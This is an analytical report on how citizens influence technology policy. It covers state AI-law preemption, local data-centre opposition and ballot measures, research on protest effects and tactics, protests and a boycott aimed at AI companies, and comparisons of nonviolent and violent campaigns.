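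In November 2025, Republicans were again looking for a way to get preemption of state AI laws through Congress (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). After that attempt failed, Trump signed the executive order against state laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

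Opponents of preemption have to win every time. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of becoming law, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is:

1 − 0.80⁵ = 0.67

The attempts to preempt state AI laws are not independent of one another, and each compromise has changed what companies would gain. A three-year ban on state laws within a federal AI law would benefit companies less than a ten-year ban with no federal rules. Citizens and state officials may have influenced the terms of preemption even if they can't prevent it.

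### Local opposition to data centres, 2025 and 2026

Developers have proposed data centres across the US, often on farmland or near homes. Opponents usually complain about electricity bills, water, noise and secrecy. They mostly write letters, sign petitions and speak at public meetings, though a few people have threatened officials. Better-funded groups also lobby and sue.

The best-known counts of blocked or delayed data centre projects come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch gives away summaries and sells detailed reports on political risks to data centres, so it has some interest in those risks looking serious. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counts a project as blocked if officials have refused it or the developer has withdrawn it because of local opposition. It counts a project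 as delayed if opposition, a lawsuit or a longer review has set back its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Planned investment | Opposition groups by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 6 blocked, others delayed | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed | 142 |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | Dozens | At least $152 billion | 396 |
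| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The 2025 figures are from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* and its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, which also gives the year's total as $156 billion. The 2026 figures are from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported the rise from 396 groups to 833. The first report covered only 28 states and the later ones covered nearly the whole country, so some of the increase in the number of groups may be due to the wider search.

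A data centre project listed as blocked or delayed may still go ahead, and local opposition may not be the only cause of the delay. In Midlothian, Virginia, the county approved a $3 billion data centre by 3 votes to 2 in October 2024, but Data Center Watch still listed it as delayed in March 2025 because it needed new power lines. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites an estimate that perhaps half of the projects due to open in 2026 will be late, with access to electricity a big reason as well as resistance. Data Center Watch warns that blaming delays only on opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape".

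Cancellations are better evidence of influence. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped another four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, possibly for other reasons.

In some towns, the sequence of events is fairly convincing evidence that voters influenced the decision. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it in July. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported a data centre for Amazon. Four council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats over a $6 billion project, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been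 local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). Councillors elsewhere can read about these defeats, which may influence their decisions even where nobody has organised a protest.

### The ballot measures of 3 November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives Redbud Consulting's count of 45. Both counts may be reasonable, because some measures covered all large industrial projects and people can disagree about which to include. Opponents of data centres won everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota.

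The measures differed a lot in what they did. Ohio had 21 of them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centres, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. In Wisconsin, one community now requires a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Several of the questions in Illinois were only advisory, so officials can ignore the answers.

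Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters across the ballot measures sided against data centres, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. The 77% is not an estimate of national opinion, since measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are numerous enough to collect signatures or persuade a council. However, national polls also show clear majorities against a data centre nearby.

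These votes are better evidence of citizens' influence than any poll, because a binding ban changes the law. Some councils would have refused the projects anyway, but where the council wanted a data centre and the voters banned it, the voters' influence is hard to dispute.

### Whether a refused data centre moves elsewhere

A plan by the developer Tract in Arizona accounted for $14 billion of the $18 billion in projects on Data Center Watch's first list of blocked projects. Tract withdrew the plan in May 2024 after residents objected. In August, it announced a similar project nearby, this time with the local mayor's support. In Virginia, the developer DC Blox withdrew one plan and three months later proposed a smaller building on the same site, farther from homes.

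Suppose ten towns each refuse a 100-megawatt data centre, and developers build eight of the ten somewhere else. The towns have avoided 1,000 megawatts of construction, but the country as a whole builds only 200 megawatts less. People near the eight new sites may also have less money or political experience than residents of the towns that refused.

Nobody has measured what share of these projects actually move elsewhere. Data center construction in the main US markets reached a record in the first half of 2026, and Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, where opposition has been strongest (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). Developers may have been avoiding hostile counties, or they may have been looking for electricity. The record also doesn't prove that opposition had no effect, since companies might have built even more without it.

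Refusing a data centre doesn't set rules for AI, even if it reduces the total number of data centres. A company can train the same model in another state, with the same safety tests or none. Scarcer computing power might slow AI development somewhat, which some opponents would welcome, but a council in Ohio can't require audits or protect anyone from an unfair hiring program.

Local opposition can lead to statewide measures. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres in 2026, according to the legislation tracker MultiState, while New York's governor launched one on the largest facilities. A group in Ohio hopes to put a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts to voters in 2027, Ballotpedia reports. A statewide ban would be harder for developers to avoid than a local one, which they may escape by moving a few miles. In Texas, the Democrats who won the 2026 races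 for governor and senator both campaigned on data centres. One called for a moratorium and the other for ending a tax break worth a projected $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). All of these measures concern buildings, electricity and taxes rather than what AI systems do.

### Residents and officials who wanted the projects

Many local officials want data centres because they bring construction work and pay property tax. Supporters say the projects bring long-overdue growth to stagnant regions, according to Fortune (2025). That is a serious argument for a small town with an ageing school and few employers, which gives up work and tax revenue if it refuses a project. The people who would have been hired may never know it, so they are less likely to come to a meeting than residents who expect to hear the cooling fans.

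Harwood, a town of about 940 people, is the best example of voters taking the other side. They voted 325 to 105 against a charter amendment that would have required independent reviews, public hearings and written reasons before the town approved a large development. Greenwood (2026) explains in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the amendment wouldn't have affected the data centre Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor opposed the amendment but also objected to treating the vote as a simple referendum on data centres. Some residents may have voted against the amendment because they liked the project, and others because they thought the new rules would discourage every kind of business.

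Opponents of the Harwood project had a fair complaint about how little notice residents got, and even people who want the tax revenue could reasonably share it. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign against the project, told Rogelberg that residents heard about it only three weeks before construction started in September 2025. The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July. The company says it holds more town halls and public meetings than the law requires.

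### What the successful campaigns had in common

Four features appear in most of the successes. The opponents had allies inside government or industry, officials faced a clear yes-or-no decision, the proposal could fail at several points, and people could see what they would lose from it. The table compares the successes with the net neutrality campaign.

| Case | Allies | Decision | Where the proposal could fail | Visible costs |
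|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPA and PIPA | Google, Wikipedia, some senators | Pass two bills or not | Either chamber, or a veto | Websites that went dark for a day |
| GM crops | Supermarkets, several governments | Approve each crop or not | EU approval, national bans, shops | Few, but many fears about food |
| State AI law moratorium | Governors, attorneys general, a few Republican senators | Keep or remove one provision | Either chamber | Deepfakes and harm to children |
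| Data centres | Some councillors | Approve a site or not | Planning boards, councils, courts, ballots | Bills, noise, water use |
| Net neutrality repeal (opponents lost) | Large websites, two of five commissioners | Repeal the rules or not | One commission vote, then the courts | Few, mostly predictions |

The net neutrality campaign failed despite having powerful allies and a clear decision to oppose, so those two features are not enough. It had only one good chance to stop the repeal before it took effect, and its allies were one vote short. It seems to matter more whether the proposal needs the allies' agreement, as it did with Blackburn, who could vote in the Senate, but not with Google, which had no vote at the FCC.

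Visible costs may also have mattered, but their effect can't be separated in these cases from the effect of having more chances to stop a proposal, because the net neutrality campaign had neither. Residents of Midlothian who opposed a data centre faced visible costs and had a yes-or-no decision and several stages at which to object, but still lost by one vote. About a third of the protested projects that Data Center Watch tracked in the second quarter of 2025 went ahead on schedule, while opponents blocked or delayed the other 66%.

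Every successful campaign was also an attempt to stop something, which is usually easier than passing a new law, such as one on safety testing, because a bill has to get through every stage of the legislative process. The cases therefore give much more reason to hope that citizens can block bad AI policy than that they can get good policy passed.

### Why famous victories can mislead

Most well-known case studies are about victories. Suppose citizens run 200 campaigns against new technologies and win 20. In 16 of the 20 victories, officials faced a clear yes-or-no decision. Someone who studied only the victories might conclude that a clear decision is a great help. But if 144 of the 180 defeats also involved one, it made no difference:

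| Invented figures | Campaigns | Victories | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear yes-or-no decision | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| No clear decision | 40 | 4 | 10% |

One failure among five cases is not enough to solve this problem. The net neutrality campaign is also an unusually famous failure, and thousands of petitions about technology have disappeared without anybody writing about them.

Citizens' influence is also hard to measure when they had allies. Google might have defeated SOPA through lobbying alone, and the governors might have persuaded enough senators to drop the moratorium without help from unions or parents. In both cases, citizens and their allies acted at the same time, so we can't tell from the records what either would have achieved alone. Allies may also have joined because of public pressure. A supermarket that stopped selling GM food was following its customers, so crediting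 only the supermarket would overlook the customers' influence.

Data centres offer the best chance to study citizens' influence better, because hundreds of local governments are making similar decisions and opponents often lose. Researchers could take every large proposal in a state, including those that nobody protested against, and compare the results in towns with and without an organised group. They would need to account for groups forming where a project is already unpopular or poorly planned. They should also follow each developer for a few years after a refusal, to see whether it built the same data centre elsewhere.

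## Studies of what protest does to opinion, votes and policy

Since researchers can't assign mass protests at random, they often compare places that had protests with places that didn't. This can mislead, because people tend to protest where opinion is already changing. If 2,000 people march against a data centre and the council then refuses it, the council might have done so without the march, because the same anger may also have produced hundreds of letters.

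Some researchers have got around this problem with natural experiments, especially ones that compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with similar places where it stayed dry.

### Rain on the Tea Party's first national rallies

*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) studied the Tea Party, a conservative US movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies in more than 500 counties. It rained that day in 588 of the 2,758 counties in the study. Some counties are wetter than others and may also vote differently, so the researchers compared rainy and dry counties with a similar historical chance of rain in April. The two groups had voted much alike in 2006 and 2008.

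Rain roughly halved attendance, lowering the share of residents who took part by 0.082 percentage points when the average share was 0.16%. The table shows how dry places later differed from rainy ones.

| Outcome | Average | Difference in dry places, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Residents at the April 2010 rallies | 0.07% | +0.065 |
| Strong supporters of the Tea Party, October 2010 | 12.0% | +5.7 |
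| How likely people said they were to vote in 2010 | 70.1% | +6.7 |
| Republican votes for the House in 2010, as a share of residents | 15.0% | +1.04 |
| Democratic votes, as a share of residents | 12.8% | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Republican share of the vote | 52.5% | +1.55 |

Republicans gained votes without Democrats clearly losing any, so the rallies probably worked mainly by getting sympathetic people to vote.

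The rallies may have affected Congress even before the election. The American Conservative Union, a campaign group, scores members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. Members from dry districts scored about 2 to 3 points higher in 2009 and 3 to 4 points higher in 2010, which is roughly one extra conservative vote out of 24. Many of those bills would have had the same result anyway. Democrats from dry districts were also 9 points more likely to retire, but only about a dozen of the 256 Democrats in the analysis retired, so a few personal decisions could have changed that figure a lot.

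Dividing the extra Republican votes by the extra protesters gives an estimate of what each protester achieved:

1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7 votes

The researchers' own figure is 12.6 votes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 21. That seems implausibly high beside the canvassing experiments, in which campaigns persuaded about one in 800 of the people they contacted close to a general election. But the figure includes any votes won in the 18 months after the rally by local groups, which people who met at the rallies often went on to start. Dry counties had about 13% more local organisers in 2010, and their residents gave about 14% more that year to a Tea Party political committee.

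Another theory is that protests work by informing politicians about public opinion. Madestam and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because a crowd made smaller by rain is not evidence of what people want. Politicians might have overlooked the weather at first, but they had more than a year to learn what the public wanted from polls and letters, and the difference in their voting records did not shrink.

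### Whether rain changed votes in other ways

The estimate for each protester is right only if rain affected votes solely by keeping people at home. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that it may have had other effects. A wet rally is less enjoyable for those who attend, and newspapers in rainy areas printed 20–25% fewer articles about the Tea Party that week. If these things also reduced the Republican vote, 12.6 is too high. But they would be effects of the rally too, so the comparison between dry and rainy places would still show that the rallies mattered.

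A more serious problem would be rain changing votes in ways unrelated to the rallies. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 potential problems of this kind for research that uses the weather. According to a summary by PoliSciData, plausible effects of this kind would often be large enough to overturn published results. The Tea Party study is probably safer than most, because rain on one Wednesday in April has few other ways to influence an election 18 months later.

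Andrew Gelman (2017) raised a different objection. Rain falls over large areas, so a storm that covers 200 neighbouring counties is closer to one piece of evidence than to 200. Gelman thinks the study has the equivalent of five or ten independent cases instead of 2,758. He still finds it believable that protests work by mobilising activists, who then do other political work.

The researchers tested for this problem by repeating their analysis with the rain from 627 April days between 1980 and 2008, which could not have affected a rally in 2009. For the Republican share of the vote, 9.1% of those days produced an effect at least as large as the real one, so by the usual 5% standard that result could be chance. When the researchers combined all their outcomes, only 2.9% of the days produced a combined effect as large as the real one. The evidence that dry weather helped the movement is therefore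 stronger than the evidence for any single number in the table.

### Nonviolent and violent protest in the 1960s

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) estimated separate effects for nonviolent and violent protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. A protest counted as violent only if the protesters used violence, so a peaceful march that the police attacked still counted as nonviolent. Wasow compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties farther away.

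| Protest and method | Change in the Democratic share of the vote, in points |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent, comparison of similar counties | +1.6 to +2.5 |
| Violent, comparison of similar counties, 1964–72 | −2.2 to −5.4 |
| Violent, April 1968 only, comparison of similar counties | −1.6 to −1.8 |
| Violent, April 1968 only, using rain | −5.6 to −7.9 |

The bottom row comes from a natural experiment. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 protests turned violent, mostly within a week, and rain made violence less likely. Democrats did better that November in mostly white counties where it had rained that week. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in April when there were few protests, had no significant link with the vote. If rain affected votes in some other way, it should have done so at those times too.

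The estimates that use rain are at least three times as large as those from comparing similar counties, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Gelman's objection about storms also applies here. The estimate for nonviolent protest doesn't come from a natural experiment, so it could be too high if activists chose to march near places that were already becoming more sympathetic.

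The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, narrowly lost the 1968 election to Richard Nixon. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April violence, and Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations. That is not the probability that the violence caused Humphrey's defeat, because Wasow assumed an effect very close to 2 points, though his estimates range from 1.5 to 7.9, and he took all of Humphrey's extra votes from Nixon and none from the third candidate, George Wallace.

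Few voters saw any of these protests in person, so most of the effect must have come through the news. In a sample of 3,213 newspaper articles, the word "march" was about two and a half times as common in coverage of nonviolent protests, and "shot" was about three times as common in coverage of violent ones. Articles tended to use the language of rights when protesters were peaceful, even if police attacked them, and to be about riots when protesters were violent, even if police showed restraint.

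Protest also seems to have affected which issues people cared about. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, a period of intense nonviolent protest, and then fell almost as quickly. Front-page headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights tended to follow nonviolent protests by a day. But Congress and newspapers also influenced the agenda themselves, so protest doesn't explain the whole rise.

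### Why the 1992 Los Angeles riot had a different effect

On 29 April 1992, a jury acquitted four white police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black man. The riot that followed killed 54 people and caused more than $1 billion of damage. Five weeks later, Californians voted on two measures to borrow money, one for public schools and one for universities. They had voted on a similar pair in June 1990.

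Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands used this coincidence to estimate the riot's effect on local support for public schools, which voters associated with the needs of Black neighbourhoods much more than they did universities:

effect = (change in support for schools) − (change in support for universities)

Subtracting the second change removes any general shift in attitudes to education spending. This left a gain of 4.9 points for schools in the Los Angeles basin and about zero in California as a whole. The gain was larger among Black voters (7.3 points) than white voters (2.8 points), and larger near where the riot began.

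Much of the gain probably came from new voters. In the week after the riot, 24,587 people in the area registered to vote, compared with about 3,600 in an average week beforehand. Some of them had been unable to register during the violence, and officials had extended the deadline. But the new registrants were more likely to be Black and to live near the riot than those who had registered just before it, and they voted just as regularly in 2004. The study's main weakness is that it covers only two elections, so it can't show whether local support for schools was already rising.

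These results are compatible with Wasow's, because the two studies measured different people's reactions. The Los Angeles study covered voters within about 30 kilometres of the riot, many of whom shared the rioters' race or knew about their grievances. Wasow's estimates using rain covered counties that were at least 90% white and up to 100 miles from the violence. A riot could easily win support nearby and lose it elsewhere. Suppose it gains a cause 5 points among 2 million local voters but costs it 1 point among 70 million others:

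local gain = 0.05 × 2,000,000 = 100,000 votes

national loss = 0.01 × 70,000,000 = 700,000 votes

Separate studies of the city and the country would correctly find that the riot helped locally but did harm nationally. The votes were also on different questions. After a riot, someone can support more money for schools and still prefer a presidential candidate who promises law and order.

The periods differed too. More than 750 Black-led protests became violent during the years Wasow studied, and one riot may win sympathy that a long series would lose. Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s were also far more destructive than recent unrest and came when racial tension was near its peak. *How urban riots influence political behavior*, which examines voting after the 2011 London riots, argues that riots can draw attention to a minority's problems and lead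 sympathetic people to vote. That requires enough sympathetic people, which is more likely in the neighbourhood of the riot than in the country as a whole.

### Experiments on disruptive tactics

It is hard to tell from real protests what effect the choice of tactics has, so some researchers have used survey experiments. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. The experiments tested "extreme" actions, meaning those people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or damaging property.

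In all six experiments, people who read about extreme actions supported the movement less than people who read about milder ones. In five of the six, they also supported the cause itself less. They seemed to see the actions as immoral, feel less connected to the activists and stop identifying with them. Even people on the activists' side reacted this way. Conservatives thought less of anti-abortion protesters who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals thought less of anti-Trump protesters who stopped cars on their way to a rally, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

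Activists may not expect this reaction. In a pilot study for the same project, 114 of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally thought it would increase public support. They may have been thinking of the people they know, who already care about the cause.

Activists can face a backlash even when their target is unpopular. In a 2018 experiment, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg showed people reports of a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the report described violence by the anti-racists, people supported them less and viewed the white nationalists, whom most participants disliked, somewhat more favourably.

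But extreme tactics can help other organisations in the same movement. The radical flank effect is the effect, helpful or harmful, that a movement's extreme wing has on support for its moderate wing. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments in which 2,772 people read about a moderate group campaigning on animal rights or the climate. People supported the moderate group more if they had also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics, probably because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. More radical demands did not have this effect.

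These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Blocking a road can make people dislike the group that does it, think better of a more polite group with the same cause, and care slightly less about that cause. Whether the movement gains overall depends on which of these changes is largest, and on whether the public can tell the groups apart. In two other experiments, published in 2024, a radical flank increased support for moderates in one and reduced support for the radicals in the other.

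In all of these experiments, people read a short description and answered questions straight away, so the results can't show whether their opinions lasted until the next day, let alone the next election. Every participant also heard about the protest. In real life, a quiet march may get no coverage, and disruption may be the only way for a small group to get any.

### Climate protests and other recent movements

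Studies of real climate protests have found small effects. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. This fits a helpful radical flank effect, but support for climate policies did not clearly change. The study also had no comparison group that had not heard about the protests, since the whole country could see the news.

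The most discouraging evidence for protesters comes from *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024). Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons studied 14 US movements between 2017 and 2022, on issues such as guns, immigration, women's rights and the environment. The protests led to a lot of online activity, but 13 of the 14 movements had almost no effect on opinions or votes. Only Black Lives Matter, after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, changed views on racial discrimination and increased votes for Democrats. Those protests were among the largest in American history, and they followed a video that millions of people had watched.

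This suggests the Tea Party was an unusual success, and the average protest probably achieves less than the famous ones. The evidence on tactics is more consistent. A meta-analysis of earlier experiments (Orazani et al., 2021) found that nonviolent movements won more support from onlookers than violent ones.

A protest's effects seem to last longer when it leaves behind local groups or newly registered voters. The Tea Party's rallies left local groups, and the effects of the rallies were still visible after 18 months. The Los Angeles riot led thousands of people to register, and they were still voting 12 years later. Public concern about civil rights in 1963 depended more on the news and faded much faster. Congress still passed the Civil Rights Act the following year, when far fewer people named civil rights as the country's main problem.

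### Marches, hunger strikes and blockades against AI companies

In 2025 and early 2026, protests at AI companies' offices usually attracted dozens or hundreds of people. In June 2025, about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. The organiser, PauseAI, wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI. It accused Google of releasing a model without promptly publishing the safety information it had promised. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint. PauseAI had also been contacting parliamentarians directly, which may have done more than the protest to get those signatures.

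That September, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop trying to build more powerful AI. Reichstadter ended the strike after about 30 days without getting that commitment. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi asked only that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that the company would stop developing the most advanced models if its rivals did too.

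Hassabis did not do so during the strike. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. The strike may have helped prompt journalists to ask this question. But Hassabis had long spoken in favour of caution and international cooperation, so he might have given the same answer anyway. His answer also didn't commit Google to anything unless all its rivals acted first.

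Another group, Stop AI, wants a permanent ban on AI that could surpass humans. Its members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office, and police arrested several of them. OpenAI did not change its plans, but the prosecutions gave the group more publicity, especially in November 2025, when an investigator from the public defender's office walked onto a stage to hand a subpoena to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

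Marches in 2026 were somewhat larger. A few hundred people walked past AI companies' offices in London in February, and about 200 marched between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco in March. The San Francisco marchers made much the same demand of all three companies as Trazzi had made of Hassabis.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

A boycott affects a company more directly than a march, because the company loses customers. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US military just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT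 rose by 295% in a day.

A rise of 295% means almost four times as many removals as the day before, which could still be a small share of users. The organisers said that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, though this included people who had only signed up or shared the campaign. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if all of them had left, the loss would have been under 0.2%:

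1.5 million ÷ 900 million = 0.17%

Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI kept the contract but added wording to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. This is one of the clearest cases of an AI company changing a decision after public criticism. The boycott was only part of the pressure, because lawyers, journalists and OpenAI's own employees had also criticised the contract.

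Research on older boycotts suggests that companies worry about more than lost sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied US boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott received a lot of media attention. QuitGPT received a lot of attention, and it was easy to join because users could switch to another chatbot in a few minutes. But many of those who left ChatGPT moved to Anthropic's Claude, which briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. A boycott like this can reward one AI company for behaving better than another, but it does little to reduce the power of AI companies as a group.

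### Which findings are likely to apply to AI

No published experiment appears to have tested how protests against AI companies affect people's views of AI. People dislike activists who harm or seriously inconvenience others, whether the cause is on the left or the right, so this finding is the most likely to apply to AI protests. Blocking an office door may annoy the public less than blocking a motorway, since it mainly affects the company's staff. A hunger strike harms only the striker, so the experiments on road blockades and property damage are a poor guide to its effects. The 2018 experiment suggests that the public would not excuse violence against AI companies or their executives, even though the companies are unpopular.

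The radical flank effect might help moderate organisations that want safety tests or audits, if the public can distinguish them from groups that block doors. That could be difficult with AI, because most people have probably never heard of any of these groups. Someone who can't tell PauseAI from Stop AI may judge both by the actions of whichever one was in the news.

The Tea Party's electoral success is much less likely to carry over to AI protests. Its rallies drew about 0.16% of residents on average. In San Francisco that would be about 1,300 people, more than six times as many as marched there in March 2026. People inspired by a Tea Party rally could vote Republican, but those inspired by an AI protest have no such obvious choice, since many Americans trust neither party on AI.

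Like canvassers, protesters may achieve more by getting existing supporters to act than by changing minds. A protest could make those supporters care more about the issue or bring them together in a group that keeps working afterwards. By that standard, a march of 200 people that produces 20 regular volunteers may achieve more than a blockade that millions see on the news and dislike.

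## Comparisons of nonviolent and violent campaigns

Political scientists have listed hundreds of campaigns from around the world and compared how often the peaceful and armed ones succeeded. Studies of individual protests can't show which methods work better over a campaign that lasts for months or years.

### How Chenoweth and Stephan counted campaigns

Chenoweth and Stephan argue in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 were more than twice as effective as violent ones. An earlier article with the same title (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) used the same 323 campaigns and found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

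They defined a campaign as a series of continuous, observable tactics in pursuit of a political objective. It could last for days or years, but it needed recognisable leaders, so a spontaneous riot didn't qualify. All but about ten of the campaigns aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or secede.

Chenoweth and Stephan drew their nonviolent and violent campaigns from different sources. For the nonviolent ones, they searched research on social movements, checked each case against other sources and asked experts which cases were missing. They took the violent ones mostly from a database of wars within countries, which includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They counted a campaign as violent if it used significant violence. They acknowledge that this simplifies many cases, such as the African National Congress in South Africa, which used both nonviolent and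 violent methods at different times.

A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated objective within two years of ending and had a "discernible effect" on the outcome. The second condition is meant to exclude victories that would have happened anyway, but it relies on the researchers' judgement. Campaigns that won only part of what they wanted, such as limited autonomy for a region, counted as limited successes and are not included in the 53% or the 26%. Campaigns still going on in 2006 counted as failures.

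### Participation, defections and backlash

Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often mainly because more people can join them. People who are unwilling or unable to fight may still join a strike or a boycott. A large campaign can disrupt the economy and is harder to suppress.

Large campaigns may also cause defections, in which soldiers, officials or business owners stop cooperating with the government. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, gives the example of Serbia in 2000, where security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators. People who serve the government have less to fear from a movement that isn't trying to kill them, so they can change sides or negotiate more safely.

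Violence against peaceful protesters can also cause a backlash. Governments can easily justify killing armed rebels, but killing unarmed people can bring more protesters onto the streets and turn foreign governments against the regime.

East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975, is one of Stephan and Chenoweth's examples. By 1980, the Indonesian army had largely destroyed the armed resistance. From 1988, a network of students and other activists organised peaceful protests instead. In November 1991, Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a funeral procession while a British filmmaker recorded it. The film caused outrage abroad, and the US Congress cut off funding for military training the next year. Indonesia's dictator, Suharto, fell in 1998, and almost 80% of East Timorese voters chose independence in a referendum in 1999. The backlash probably helped East Timor gain independence,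 but Suharto's fall also had causes within Indonesia. The case also shows how hard it is to classify campaigns as violent or nonviolent, because the resistance kept an armed wing throughout.

The statistical evidence for these mechanisms is mixed. When governments responded with violence, the odds of full success rather than failure were about six times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for violent ones. Security forces defected in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. But after Stephan and Chenoweth accounted for other factors, nonviolent campaigns were not significantly more likely to cause defections. Their data also don't show whether soldiers defected before or after the government began to collapse. Soldiers have good reason to abandon a government that is about to fall, so some defections may have resulted from a campaign's success rather than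 caused it.

### Lower success rates since 2010

Chenoweth's 2020 essay extends the count to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019. The table covers the 565 that had ended.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Both kinds of campaign have succeeded less often recently. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded. The gap in percentage points is about the same as over the whole period, but the well-known 53% success rate for nonviolent campaigns is much too high an estimate for one today.

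These are still close to the newest figures available. According to Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, the latest public version of the dataset also ends in 2019, and a version that runs to 2021 has no release date.

Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the campaigns. The average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers can now gather a crowd quickly through social media, but they often lack an organisation that can plan a general strike or negotiate afterwards. Violent fringes also appeared in more than half of nonviolent campaigns after 2010, up from 30 to 35% between the 1970s and 2010.

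Governments' responses have changed too. After 2007, 92% of nonviolent campaigns faced some form of lethal violence, compared with 80% between 1900 and 2006, according to a summary of Chenoweth's earlier research in the Peace Science Digest. Chenoweth doubts that greater brutality explains the decline, because mass killings of nonviolent protesters have become rarer. But governments have learned to infiltrate and divide movements. Maksimovic (2026), in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, puts more weight on this adaptation and argues that the theory of nonviolent struggle is outdated rather than fundamentally flawed.

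Some of the decline in success rates may come from better records. Chenoweth points out that the internet has made it easier to learn about protests that would once have gone unreported. If researchers now find more of the small campaigns that fail, the recorded success rate will fall even if campaigns are as effective as before.

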